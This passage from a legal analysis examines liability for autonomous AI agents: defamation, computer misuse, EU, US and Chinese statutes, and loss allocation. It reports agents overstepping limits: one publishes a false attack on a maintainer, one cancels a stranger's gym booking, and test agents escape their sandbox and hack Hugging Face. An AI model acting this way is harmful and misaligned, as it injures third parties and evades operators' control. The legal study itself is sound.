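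The operator set up the blog, gave the agent access to it and let it publish without review. If the agent is a tool, the operator published the post, much as a newspaper owner publishes articles without having read them. In response, the operator could cite the English case *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), in which the judge excused internet providers that merely carried defamatory messages and required knowing involvement in publishing the relevant words. The operator knew that the agent would publish something, but not what. The High Court of Australia took a broader view in *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), finding that news companies had published strangers' comments by running Facebook pages that encouraged commenting. An operator who builds an automatic publisher seems more involved than either an internet provider or the host of a comment page.

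The degree of fault that a claimant must prove in a defamation case differs greatly between countries. In England, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the publisher meant harm or was careless about the truth, but must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Shambaugh's impression that some commenters sided with the agent would help him show this, though he would need firmer evidence.

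In the United States, a private person must prove at least negligence, and a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The operator had not read the post, so they could hardly have doubted it. The Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. A lawyer might cite the message "you respond, dont ask me" as evidence of this, but it suggests indifference to routine comments more than a suspicion that the agent was lying. The claim is therefore much stronger if a court treats Shambaugh as a private person. He has a good argument for that status because, although he maintains widely used software, he had not sought public attention in this dispute.

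The operator might cite an American defamation case that OpenAI won in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court found no negligence, and reasoned that the journalist had been warned about errors and did not believe the answer. MJ Rathbun's post differed because it appeared on a public blog where many people read it, and the operator had no testing programme like the one OpenAI could point to.

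Uncertainty about who directed the attack matters less for defamation than for most other claims. Civil courts decide facts by what is more likely than not. Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, which is too low to prove a deliberate attack. But a defamation claim based on the operator letting the agent publish without review doesn't require that proof. The agent may also have written some of the combative lines in its persona file, but that matters little because the operator still chose to let it publish.

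The operator hurt their position by leaving the post online after learning of the criticism. Under English law, a person who can remove a defamatory statement and chooses not to may become responsible for its continued publication. American courts are less likely to treat the failure to remove it as a new wrong, but a jury could still view it unfavorably. The false quotations in Ars Technica are harder to attribute to the operator because they resulted from a journalist's separate mistake.

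Before any of this, Shambaugh would have to identify the operator. American courts can order companies such as GitHub to disclose an account holder's details, usually after the claimant shows some evidence for the claim. English courts can make similar orders against innocent intermediaries. The details a company holds may be false.

His other claims look weak. The agent used its own accounts, and nothing in the published record suggests that it broke into a computer. A negligence claim would be subject to the rules that limit damages for distress and economic loss, and courts are reluctant to let claimants use negligence to avoid the limits of defamation law.

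### Computer misuse and the Melbourne gym

For computer-misuse offences, prosecutors must prove what the operator intended or knew, and the agent's text about its plans is at most indirect evidence of that. The table covers the main federal offences in the United States and Australia, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990.

| Country | Main access offence | State of mind about access | Fault about damage |
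|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Entering a computer without permission, or going beyond the permission given, and obtaining information | Intentional access; courts often look for notice that permission was missing | After intentional unauthorised access, recklessness suffices for one offence, and a lesser one needs no fault about the damage |
| United Kingdom | Making a computer perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access to programs or data | Intention to gain access, and actual knowledge that it is unauthorised | Recklessness suffices, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised |
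| Australia | Causing unauthorised access to, or changes in, data protected by an access control | Intention to cause the access or change, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Recklessness suffices, but the person must know that the change is unauthorised |

A careless operator in the UK or Australia therefore usually commits no offence, even if the intrusion was easy to foresee. The American statute allows more scope for liability when damage results, but the initial access must still be intentional. An operator who orders an agent to break into a system is as guilty as someone who uses any other hacking tool. The difficult cases fall between these two, where an operator asks for a result and suspects that the agent will break into a system to get it.

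Andrew's question about the waiting list is such a case, and on the published facts a prosecution looks weak. If the agent had already cancelled the stranger's place before Andrew asked, as The Next Web reports, he could not have intended the cancellation. If the cancellation came afterwards, a prosecutor would have to prove that he meant the agent to change another customer's booking and knew that he had no permission. Asking whether the agent could move him up is thin evidence of either. His knowledge of the earlier workaround helps the prosecutor only a little, because foreseeing a risk is not the same as knowing. Because the system had no check on cancellations, the parties might also dispute whether an access control protected that data.

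The stranger would also have difficulty suing Andrew. They had no contract with him, suffered no injury and lost at most the value of a class they had not yet secured. Australian law on economic loss is somewhat more generous than English law. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), the High Court of Australia allowed potato growers to recover after a company introduced a crop disease to a neighbouring farm, which closed a valuable market to them. The growers were a small, identifiable group who could not protect themselves. The next person on a waiting list is also identifiable and unable to protect themselves, but their loss is tiny. A claim that Andrew interfered with the stranger's arrangement with the gym would fail without proof that he intended to.

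The gym, or the company that runs its booking system, has a better claim if Andrew accepted terms that prohibited automated booking or tampering with other people's reservations. Contract liability generally doesn't require proof that he was careless. Damages might cover the cost of investigating and correcting the booking, but closing his account is the more likely remedy. A court might also hold that the company's missing check contributed to the loss. All of these claims would be stronger if he gave the agent the same kind of task again, because he could no longer say that its methods surprised him.

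### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, an American appeals court considered a situation close to the operator's. The AI company Perplexity offers Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can look for products and start purchases. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label them in a way that would let Amazon block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

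Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, and its California equivalent. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on an earlier case in which a company had accessed Facebook with users' permission but against Facebook's wishes.

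The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges reasoned that an assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the user was the one who gained access. At the hearing in June, Stockopedia reported, one judge had suggested an analogy less favourable to Perplexity, in which the user gives the company a key and the company enters. Another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. The court avoided both issues by focusing on whose computer communicated with Amazon.

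The court's reasoning helps Perplexity but could hurt people who run their own agents. On a home installation of OpenClaw, the operator's machine contacts the website directly, with no assistant company in between. Under the court's reasoning, the operator is the one who gains access and could not shift that role to the agent. This agrees with the *Restatement*'s view of software as a tool.

The judges were reluctant to read the statute in a way that "could expose users themselves to criminal liability", as quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), and they did not hold that users break the law by sending agents to sites that prohibit them. An operator who uses their own login to buy groceries is therefore an unlikely defendant in a hacking case, though the judges left tort claims open. The decision is much less reassuring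 for someone whose agent uses a flaw to alter another customer's booking, since that customer never gave permission and the operator's own account does not authorize the change.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, praises the decision for replacing a bad precedent. In comments published with the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for users. He points to a footnote where the court preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. Goldman is concerned that people could incur serious liability by visiting a site without studying its terms, but he also notes that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that the law might reasonably respect them.

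The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. The complaint now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case is back in the district court, so the August decision settled only the temporary order.

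Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, and showed its users a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" breached conditions they had agreed to. Such a notice could matter a great deal to an operator because it removes any doubt about permission. But an unattended agent might receive it while the operator is asleep. If a human employee had read the notice, the law would often treat the employer as knowing its contents, but it does not automatically treat an owner as knowing what a tool receives. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the operator saw the notice or deliberately avoided seeing it. A contract claim could succeed without such proof.

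Contract claims can be expensive. Ropes & Gray recall that the company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over collecting public profiles, but later lost a contract claim under LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. A hobbyist would rarely cause losses on that scale, though a small firm that collects data commercially might.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

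OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that agents running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI both supplied the models and ran the agents, so its position here resembles an operator's.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit uses the same California hacking statute as Amazon's claim, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. LASST also relies on a California provision that bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

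That provision does not remove the need to prove knowledge, so the complaint focuses on what OpenAI knew. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the alleged events. OpenAI tested the model's hacking abilities without the filters it uses in its products. In May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software tool, and in June they took control of that tool. OpenAI shut the tool down on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, using leaked Hugging Face credentials and a malicious dataset.

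If LASST proves this, it will have shown that OpenAI continued after a clear warning. OpenAI could still answer that knowing agents had escaped once is different from knowingly causing them to enter Hugging Face. The court's choice between these views would matter to small operators, who often learn that an agent can misbehave from a first, less serious incident. If the court treated such a warning as sufficient knowledge, Andrew's knowledge of the earlier workaround might be enough for a later intrusion. Otherwise, he would have to know about the particular access.

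LASST may lose before a court reaches that point. It sued under California's unfair-competition law, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered a loss of its own. To show one, LASST relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing others about the incident. The argument has some support, because the Supreme Court of California accepted a similar claim based on diverted staff time in 2023. Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not sued, according to LASST's founder. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

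California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, a wrong that endangers the community at large. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

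Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. In a negligence case, *The T.J. Hooper* would weaken that argument, since a common practice can still be careless. OpenAI also points to the technical reports it published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Neither case has reached trial, and the allegations in the complaints remain unproven.

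A public-nuisance claim is unlikely against a single hobbyist, whose agent seldom endangers a whole community. A foreseeability argument would apply more easily. The state's case against OpenAI rests on repeated escapes that the company allegedly saw or missed. Few individuals have such a record, but an operator who ignores several warnings from the same agent would begin to build one.

The remedies sought also limit what we can learn from these cases. LASST wants court orders and legal fees, and Bonta wants changes to OpenAI's business, penalties and the surrender of profits. Neither asks a court to calculate what an operator owes to a stranger whose bookings, records or reputation an agent has damaged. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic also considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. A victim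 who suffered a large loss and could identify the operator could bring the damages claim missing from these suits. PocketOS's car-rental customers came closer to that position than Shambaugh or the person on the gym's waiting list.

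## Which statutes cover hobbyists and small firms

Anyone can be sued for negligence, but most statutes apply only to people in a defined role, such as a manufacturer or a professional user. An operator who fits none of the definitions has no duties under those statutes.

In the EU, a person harmed by an AI agent may have very different rights depending on whether a hobbyist or a small firm runs it, even when the loss is the same. Suppose a hobbyist and a five-person walking-tour firm install the same version of OpenClaw with the same model. The hobbyist's agent answers personal email, makes bookings and writes a blog. The firm's agent answers customers, changes their bookings and writes the firm's blog. Either agent could send someone's details to a thief, delete their photographs or publish a false attack on them.

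These laws mainly distinguish between private and business activity, not between one person and several. The solo developer with the booking platform runs a business, so most of what follows about the firm also applies to that developer.

### Personal use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives most of its duties to "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", the people and organisations that use them under their own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A firm that runs an agent is therefore a deployer, but a hobbyist is not. A freelancer whose agent handles both the family calendar and clients' invoices could hardly claim the exception for the invoices.

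The firm's duties are light for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed the duty to train staff in July. Deployers such as this firm must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. For five people, an hour's training on hostile emails and approval prompts might be enough.

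The firm must also disclose that a text is AI-written if it publishes the text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If the firm's agent posted an unreviewed article about a public controversy, the firm would have to label it, but the hobbyist would not have to label the same article. Readers would know from the label that AI wrote the article, but the label would do little for the reputation of anyone the article defamed.

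Providers have two further transparency duties. They must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply immediately. Providers must also design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that this duty got no extra time.

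It is unclear who counts as the provider of a self-hosted agent under the Act. OpenClaw contains no model, so the complete AI system exists only after an operator connects one. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system and either places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. Putting into service includes first use for one's own purposes. A firm that combines OpenClaw, a model and an email plugin and presents the result to customers as its own assistant could therefore be the provider. The exclusion for personal use mentions only deployers, so even a hobbyist might in theory be a provider, though a regulator would have little reason to pursue one.

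OpenClaw's maintainers might also be providers. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency duties. The maintainers could answer that they supply a component and do so outside any commercial activity.

The firm would take on much heavier duties if it used its agent to rank job applicants, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Someone becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they change an ordinary AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, substantially modify a system that is already high-risk, or put their own name on one. Adding a calendar skill or rewriting SOUL.md would not normally make the firm such a provider, but adding a one-line instruction to reject weak applicants might. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and have it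 assessed before use.

The European Union has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts that already have their own safety laws. Once the rules apply, the firm could expect little help from the framework's maintainers. An original provider must normally give the new provider documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of open-source tools are also exempt from having to sign a written agreement about technical help.

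For most breaches of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small firm is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €500,000 would therefore pay at most €15,000, and national authorities must consider whether it can survive the penalty. The injured person receives none of this money and has no claim for damages under the Act.

### Software as a product

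In early 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on compensation for harm from AI. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes the new Product Liability Directive as the main remaining EU scheme of no-fault liability for such harm. Under this directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its manufacturer was careless.

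Software now counts as a product under the EU Product Liability Directive, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. The directive's text, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and excludes "the mere source code of software". Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software at no charge can still count as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange, as IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) notes.

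OpenClaw's foundation, which is funded by donations and gives its code away, is probably exempt, but a hosting company that sells servers with OpenClaw preinstalled probably isn't. According to Wolf Theiss, manufacturers that build free software into commercial products may be liable for damage caused by its defects, even though the original developers are not.

An operator who only uses a product is not its manufacturer, but the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Liability also requires that someone has placed the product on the market or put it into service, meaning its first use in a commercial activity. The walking-tour firm could meet both conditions by assembling an agent and using it for customers' bookings. The firm could reply that it only configured other people's software, and no court has yet decided how much assembly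 makes a user a manufacturer. This argument does not apply to the hobbyist, because their use is not commercial.

An operator could also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product and then supplying it to others or putting it into service. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee;
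- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the level of risk.

OpenClaw's maintainers expect people to add skills and edit instruction files, so ordinary customisation would rarely make someone a manufacturer. Removing a built-in login and selling the result might. While the German law was being passed, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, asked for wording to clarify that installation, maintenance and repair do not normally make a business a manufacturer. It worried that injured customers would pursue a local tradesperson simply because that business was nearest. A consultant who sets up agents for small firms could be pursued for the same reason.

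Even in a claim against a manufacturer, the directive covers few of the losses that agents have caused so far. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* limits compensation to natural persons, so a company cannot claim. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

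| Loss | Within the directive? |
|---|---|
| A customer's family photographs, wiped by an agent | Yes |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No, because the data was professional |
| The stranger's place on the gym's waiting list | No |
| Customer records sent to a thief | No, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| Damage to Shambaugh's reputation | No, unless it led to a diagnosed psychological illness |

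For losses that do qualify, the directive makes proof much easier. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A claimant could use this to obtain the private logs missing from most of the reported incidents. The hobbyist's neighbour would have no such right against the hobbyist under the directive, because the hobbyist is not a manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) confirms that claims remain possible under other national rules, such as the French rule on things in a person's keeping.

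### Which countries have met the deadline

The 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws that put the directive into effect. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, so older versions of OpenClaw remain under the old rules. However, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. OpenClaw's maintainers release updates several times a month, so this could happen soon.

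By 5 December, at least five EU member states had adopted laws implementing the Product Liability Directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 member states in late summer and found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Slovakia followed, according to Wolf Theiss. The German parliament passed its act in the second week of October, according to the governing coalition's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German act applies from 9 December and exempts open-source software supplied outside a business.

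| Position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| No law as of late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania, Slovenia |
| Draft law in late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden |
| First steps only in late summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known progress in late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

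Some of the states in the last three rows may have changed status during the autumn. The Netherlands, for example, already had a bill in parliament.

The delays matter because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against another private party. In a state that misses the deadline, someone harmed by a defective agent would have to rely on the old product law or on negligence until the new law takes effect. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products supplied after 8 December, while Slovenia's would cover only products supplied after it comes into force. Two people harmed by the same software in the same week could therefore have different rights depending on where they live.

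Austria published a draft in October but had sent no bill to parliament by 4 December. That day, Januschewsky (2026) argued in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this directive matters more than the AI Act for small firms that build software. Januschewsky builds tools with an AI coding agent and was about to start a beta test of RockerMail, the first that other people would also use. This is a common way for a user to become a manufacturer. The argument is weaker for a firm that only runs an agent, because it is doubtful that the firm counts as a manufacturer but certain that it has duties as a deployer.

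### Security duties for people who supply software

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, requires manufacturers to make software and connected devices secure and to keep repairing them. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Running an agent does not by itself give the hobbyist or the firm any duties under the Act. If the firm sold its walking-tour agent to other guides, it would become a manufacturer and would have to assess the risks, handle reports of flaws and supply security updates.

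Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty also covers products that were on the market before that date. Authorities cannot fine a small manufacturer for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection could fit that definition, although OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports of it as a known risk. A company that sells a product based on OpenClaw might therefore have to report an attack that the maintainers do not regard as a flaw.

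The regulation has a category with lighter duties for open-source projects, the "steward", which is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. OpenClaw's foundation seems to fit. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited flaws, but authorities cannot fine it. The article that sets out these duties does not apply until December 2027, so on the wording of the regulation the reporting duty currently binds only manufacturers. A hobbyist who maintains a plugin alone cannot be a steward, since only an organisation qualifies, and is a manufacturer only if they supply the plugin commercially.

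Unlike a directive, the Cyber Resilience Act applies without a national law, but each EU member state has to decide who enforces it. Germany had not finished doing so a month after the reporting duty began. Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026) records that the implementing bill cleared its committee on 14 October.

### Data protection and posts about strangers

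The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to covering both operators. It applies to almost any handling of information about an identifiable person, but it exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity". The hobbyist therefore has no GDPR duties when the agent reads letters from friends or keeps an address book, but the exemption doesn't cover the firm's handling of its customers' emails.

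A hobbyist loses the household exemption by publishing. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put up a web page about her colleagues. She had no commercial purpose, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover information made available to an indefinite number of people. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court held that a home security camera also fell outside the exemption because it filmed a public street and so was directed outwards from the owner's private setting.

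If MJ Rathbun's operator lived in the EU, the post about Shambaugh would therefore probably come under the GDPR, even if the operator's motives were private. The operator would need a lawful basis for publishing information about him and would have to keep it accurate. Shambaugh could ask for the post to be removed, complain to a data protection authority without paying a court fee, and claim compensation for distress, which negligence law seldom provides. The operator might invoke the separate protection for journalism, which the court has extended to people who are not professional journalists. That defence would be easier to make if someone had checked the post.

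The law is less clear when a private agent acts on a stranger without publishing anything. An agent like Andrew's handles another person's booking on a company's computer. This activity is arguably directed outwards, like the camera in *Ryneš*. But the hobbyist is arranging their own leisure, which is highly personal, and the reasoning in *Lindqvist* depended on a large audience. The same doubt arises if a hostile email tricks the hobbyist's agent into sending a friend's letters to a single thief.

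If the firm's agent leaked customers' records in the same way, the firm would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would also have to tell the customers if the risk to them was high. After hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. However, the organisation has to prove that its precautions were appropriate, and the fear that criminals will misuse stolen data can count as a loss that deserves compensation. A firm that had kept a deployment record and given the agent narrow credentials could offer both as evidence of its precautions.

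### California, Colorado and Congress

The United States has no general federal statute on AI liability. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers an unusually wide range of defendants. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It has no exemption for private use or small firms, so in a Californian court it would apply to both operators, OpenClaw's maintainers and the model provider.

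Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove negligence, defamation or another claim to hold a hobbyist or small firm liable, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. A court that regards an agent as the operator's tool would reject the defence that the agent acted autonomously even without the statute. The statute mainly saves the claimant from having to argue about that defence, which helps someone with a small claim and no lawyer more than it helps a large company.

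Colorado's 2024 law was narrower, covering AI that influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. It exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from much of the paperwork if they did not train the system on their own data. The legislature postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a lighter one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement drops the risk programmes and impact assessments for everyone, so small firms no longer need most of the exemption. It mainly requires deployers to tell people that an automated system is involved and to explain decisions that go against them. The firm would be covered if its agent screened job applicants in Colorado, but neither operator would be covered for an agent that answers email or books a gym class.

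Of the bills in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, deals most directly with how liability is divided between developers and deployers. It would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer mainly for substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. As under the EU directive, an operator who used an agent roughly as its makers intended would usually be safe from this kind of claim, but one who removed its protections might not be. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The more recent bills on frontier AI focus on companies developing the most capable models and largely don't affect hobbyists and small firms.

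### China's warnings and restrictions

Chinese authorities responded to OpenClaw by name, and much sooner than Western legislators. In early February 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned through its vulnerability database that badly configured installations were open to attack. In March, the national computer emergency centre warned about prompt injection, mistaken deletions, malicious plugins and flaws in the software. It told users to keep the management port off the public internet, isolate the agent and limit its permissions.

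These warnings were advice and applied equally to hobbyists and companies. According to press reports in March, the authorities also imposed narrower restrictions, telling government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including large banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Meanwhile, some local governments offered subsidies to businesses built on it, including one-person companies.

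The Chinese restrictions therefore depend on where the agent runs, whereas most of the European rules depend on the operator's role. A ban on running agents on office computers is quick to issue and easy to check, and it keeps agents away from some of the most sensitive records. But it doesn't protect a stranger whose booking is cancelled by an agent that a hobbyist runs at home. This gap matters because many of the exposed instances in the March scans were on Chinese cloud services.

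### Whether hobbyists should be exempt

Exemptions for private use have three main justifications. Compliance would be a heavy burden for hobbyists, who have no staff to write risk assessments and earn nothing to pay for them. Inspections would intrude on private life, because an agent's logs contain its operator's letters, appointments and searches. Enforcement would also strain authorities, because there may be millions of installations, many of them anonymous, and an authority that investigated every mistaken email would have no time for companies whose systems affect far more people. Germany's experience with Wi-Fi liability suggests that a broad duty can also discourage harmless sharing.

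Negligence, defamation and computer-misuse rules still apply to exempt hobbyists, as supporters of exemptions can point out. But those rules leave many losses uncompensated and take effect only after the harm.

One argument against exemptions is that a person harmed by an agent is no better off because its operator doesn't run a business. Legislators could once assume that private use of a computer mostly affected the user. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between threats to an agent and threats through it. An attacker might steal the hobbyist's own files, which mostly harms the hobbyist, or might use the agent to deceive everyone in the hobbyist's address book. An exemption based on private purpose would cover both cases, even though the second harms other people.

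EU law already regulates some hobbies because they affect strangers. People who fly drones for fun must register as operators if the drone weighs at least 250 grams, or if it carries a camera and is not a toy. Legislators judged that people under a falling drone or in front of its camera need protection whatever the pilot's motive. The burden is also small, since an individual can register in a few minutes. However, drones are easier to regulate than AI agents because a drone's weight is known at purchase, while an OpenClaw installation can gain new abilities at any time through a new skill.

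The burden and privacy arguments justify exempting hobbyists from risk assessments and inspections, but they are much weaker against duties to provide a working contact address and to stop an agent after learning it is harming someone. Neither duty requires a lawyer or exposes the operator's private correspondence to an inspector. If these duties had applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, Shambaugh could have asked for the agent to be shut down on the first day. They would still be difficult to enforce against anonymous operators.

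The exemptions should probably end where an agent begins to act on outsiders, as the GDPR cases suggest. An agent that sorts its operator's photographs would stay exempt, while one that publishes posts or changes records on other people's systems would not. Most persistent agents would lose the exemption on their first day, because people install them to send messages and make bookings. That is a good reason to keep the duties few, but it also shows that little of a typical agent's activity is private in the sense the exemptions assume.

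### Who is covered by what

The table shows how the statutes apply to the hobbyist and the five-person firm in December 2026, assuming that each only runs the agent and does not sell it.

| Law | Hobbyist | Five-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general duties | Exempt as a deployer | Staff literacy; labels on some unreviewed AI-written text; possibly a provider's transparency duties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Exempt as a deployer | From 2 December 2027, if the agent does something on the high-risk list, such as ranking job applicants |
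| EU Product Liability Directive | Not liable | Liable only if a court treats it as the agent's manufacturer, and only where national law is in place |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No duties | No duties |
| GDPR | Exempt for private correspondence; covered for public posts about people; unclear for other acts affecting strangers | Covered |
| California's AB 316 | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's replacement law | Not covered | From 1 January 2027, if the agent influences important decisions about people, such as hiring |
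| China's measures on OpenClaw | Advice only | Advice only, unless the firm is state-owned |

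## How losses are divided among operators, software authors, model providers and insurers

Someone who wins a claim against an operator may still collect very little, because few hobbyists or small firms have enough savings to pay for a client's deleted database. Having little to lose also affects how careful operators are beforehand. Economists who study accidents look for the division of losses that would lead each party to take the precautions that are worth their cost, and that division depends heavily on how much money each party has.

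### Why an operator may skip a worthwhile precaution

The economic analysis starts from the Hand formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm. Judge Hand set out the formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that sank. He left a third of the loss with the barge's owner, because its attendant was away without an excuse, and assigned a third to each of the two companies whose men had checked the barge's ropes.

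Suppose an agent has access to a client's database, and losing the database would cost the client $500,000. Without special precautions, the chance of losing it is 1% a year. Separate backups and accounts with fewer permissions would cost the operator $2,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.1%. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm, or probability times loss, falls from $5,000 a year to $500. The precautions prevent $4,500 in expected harm a year and cost $2,000, so the operator should take them.

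Now suppose that the operator owns $50,000 and has no insurance. Under strict liability, an accident would cost the operator only that $50,000, so the expected payment falls only from $500 to $50. An operator who thinks only about money will not spend $2,000 to save $450, and the client will bear $450,000 of any loss.

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such people tend to take too little care, and that a negligence rule gives them a somewhat stronger incentive than strict liability, because taking care frees them from liability under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. Here, however, the operator with $50,000 who skips the precaution faces an expected liability of only $500, so even a negligence rule gives too little incentive to take it.

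| Operator's assets | Saving from the precaution under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the operator spend the $2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $450 | $500 | No |
| $210,000 | $1,890 | $2,100 | Only under negligence |
| $500,000 or more | $4,500 | $5,000 | Yes |

The choice of rule changes the outcome only for operators with between $200,000 and about $222,000. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care takes money, not just effort. This doesn't happen in this example, where allowing for the $2,000 already spent moves the upper threshold by only about $200.

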